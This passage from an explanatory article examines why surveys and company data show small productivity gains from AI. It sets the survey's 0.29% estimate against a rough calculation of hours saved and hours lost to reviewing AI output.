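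The samples match the makeup of each economy fairly well, and central banks ran three of the four surveys. The same executives' forecasts of their own sales and staffing have been accurate. But the 0.29% depends on rough answer categories, and the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. Few executives can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in three years. The survey ended almost a year ago, before the current generation of models.

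Evidence from company accounts is also unclear. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. One explanation it offers is that firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. In the British data, however, Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Either pattern would distort a simple comparison between heavy users of AI and other companies.

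Neither study measured how much time staff spend reviewing AI output, so they can't show how much of the shortfall review explains. A rough calculation suggests that it is a minor cause compared with how little people used AI. American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If it made them twice as fast during those hours, they would gain 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Losing 37% of that gain to rework, Workday's figure, would lower it by 1.7 points to 2.8%, but light use would keep the gain below 5% even without any rework.

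Other causes must account for most of the gap between 2.8% and the reported 0.29%. Some firms in the average do not use AI, and some that do probably get much less than a doubling of speed. Saved hours raise sales per employee only if the company sells more or employs fewer people, and more than 90% of the executives reported no effect on employment.

Less checking saves much more time where people use AI for most of the day. If the insurer's clerks check every claim, review is nearly all of their work, so the amount they check largely determines how many hours the insurer can save. An executive who uses AI for an hour a week to draft emails would save little time even if checking took none.
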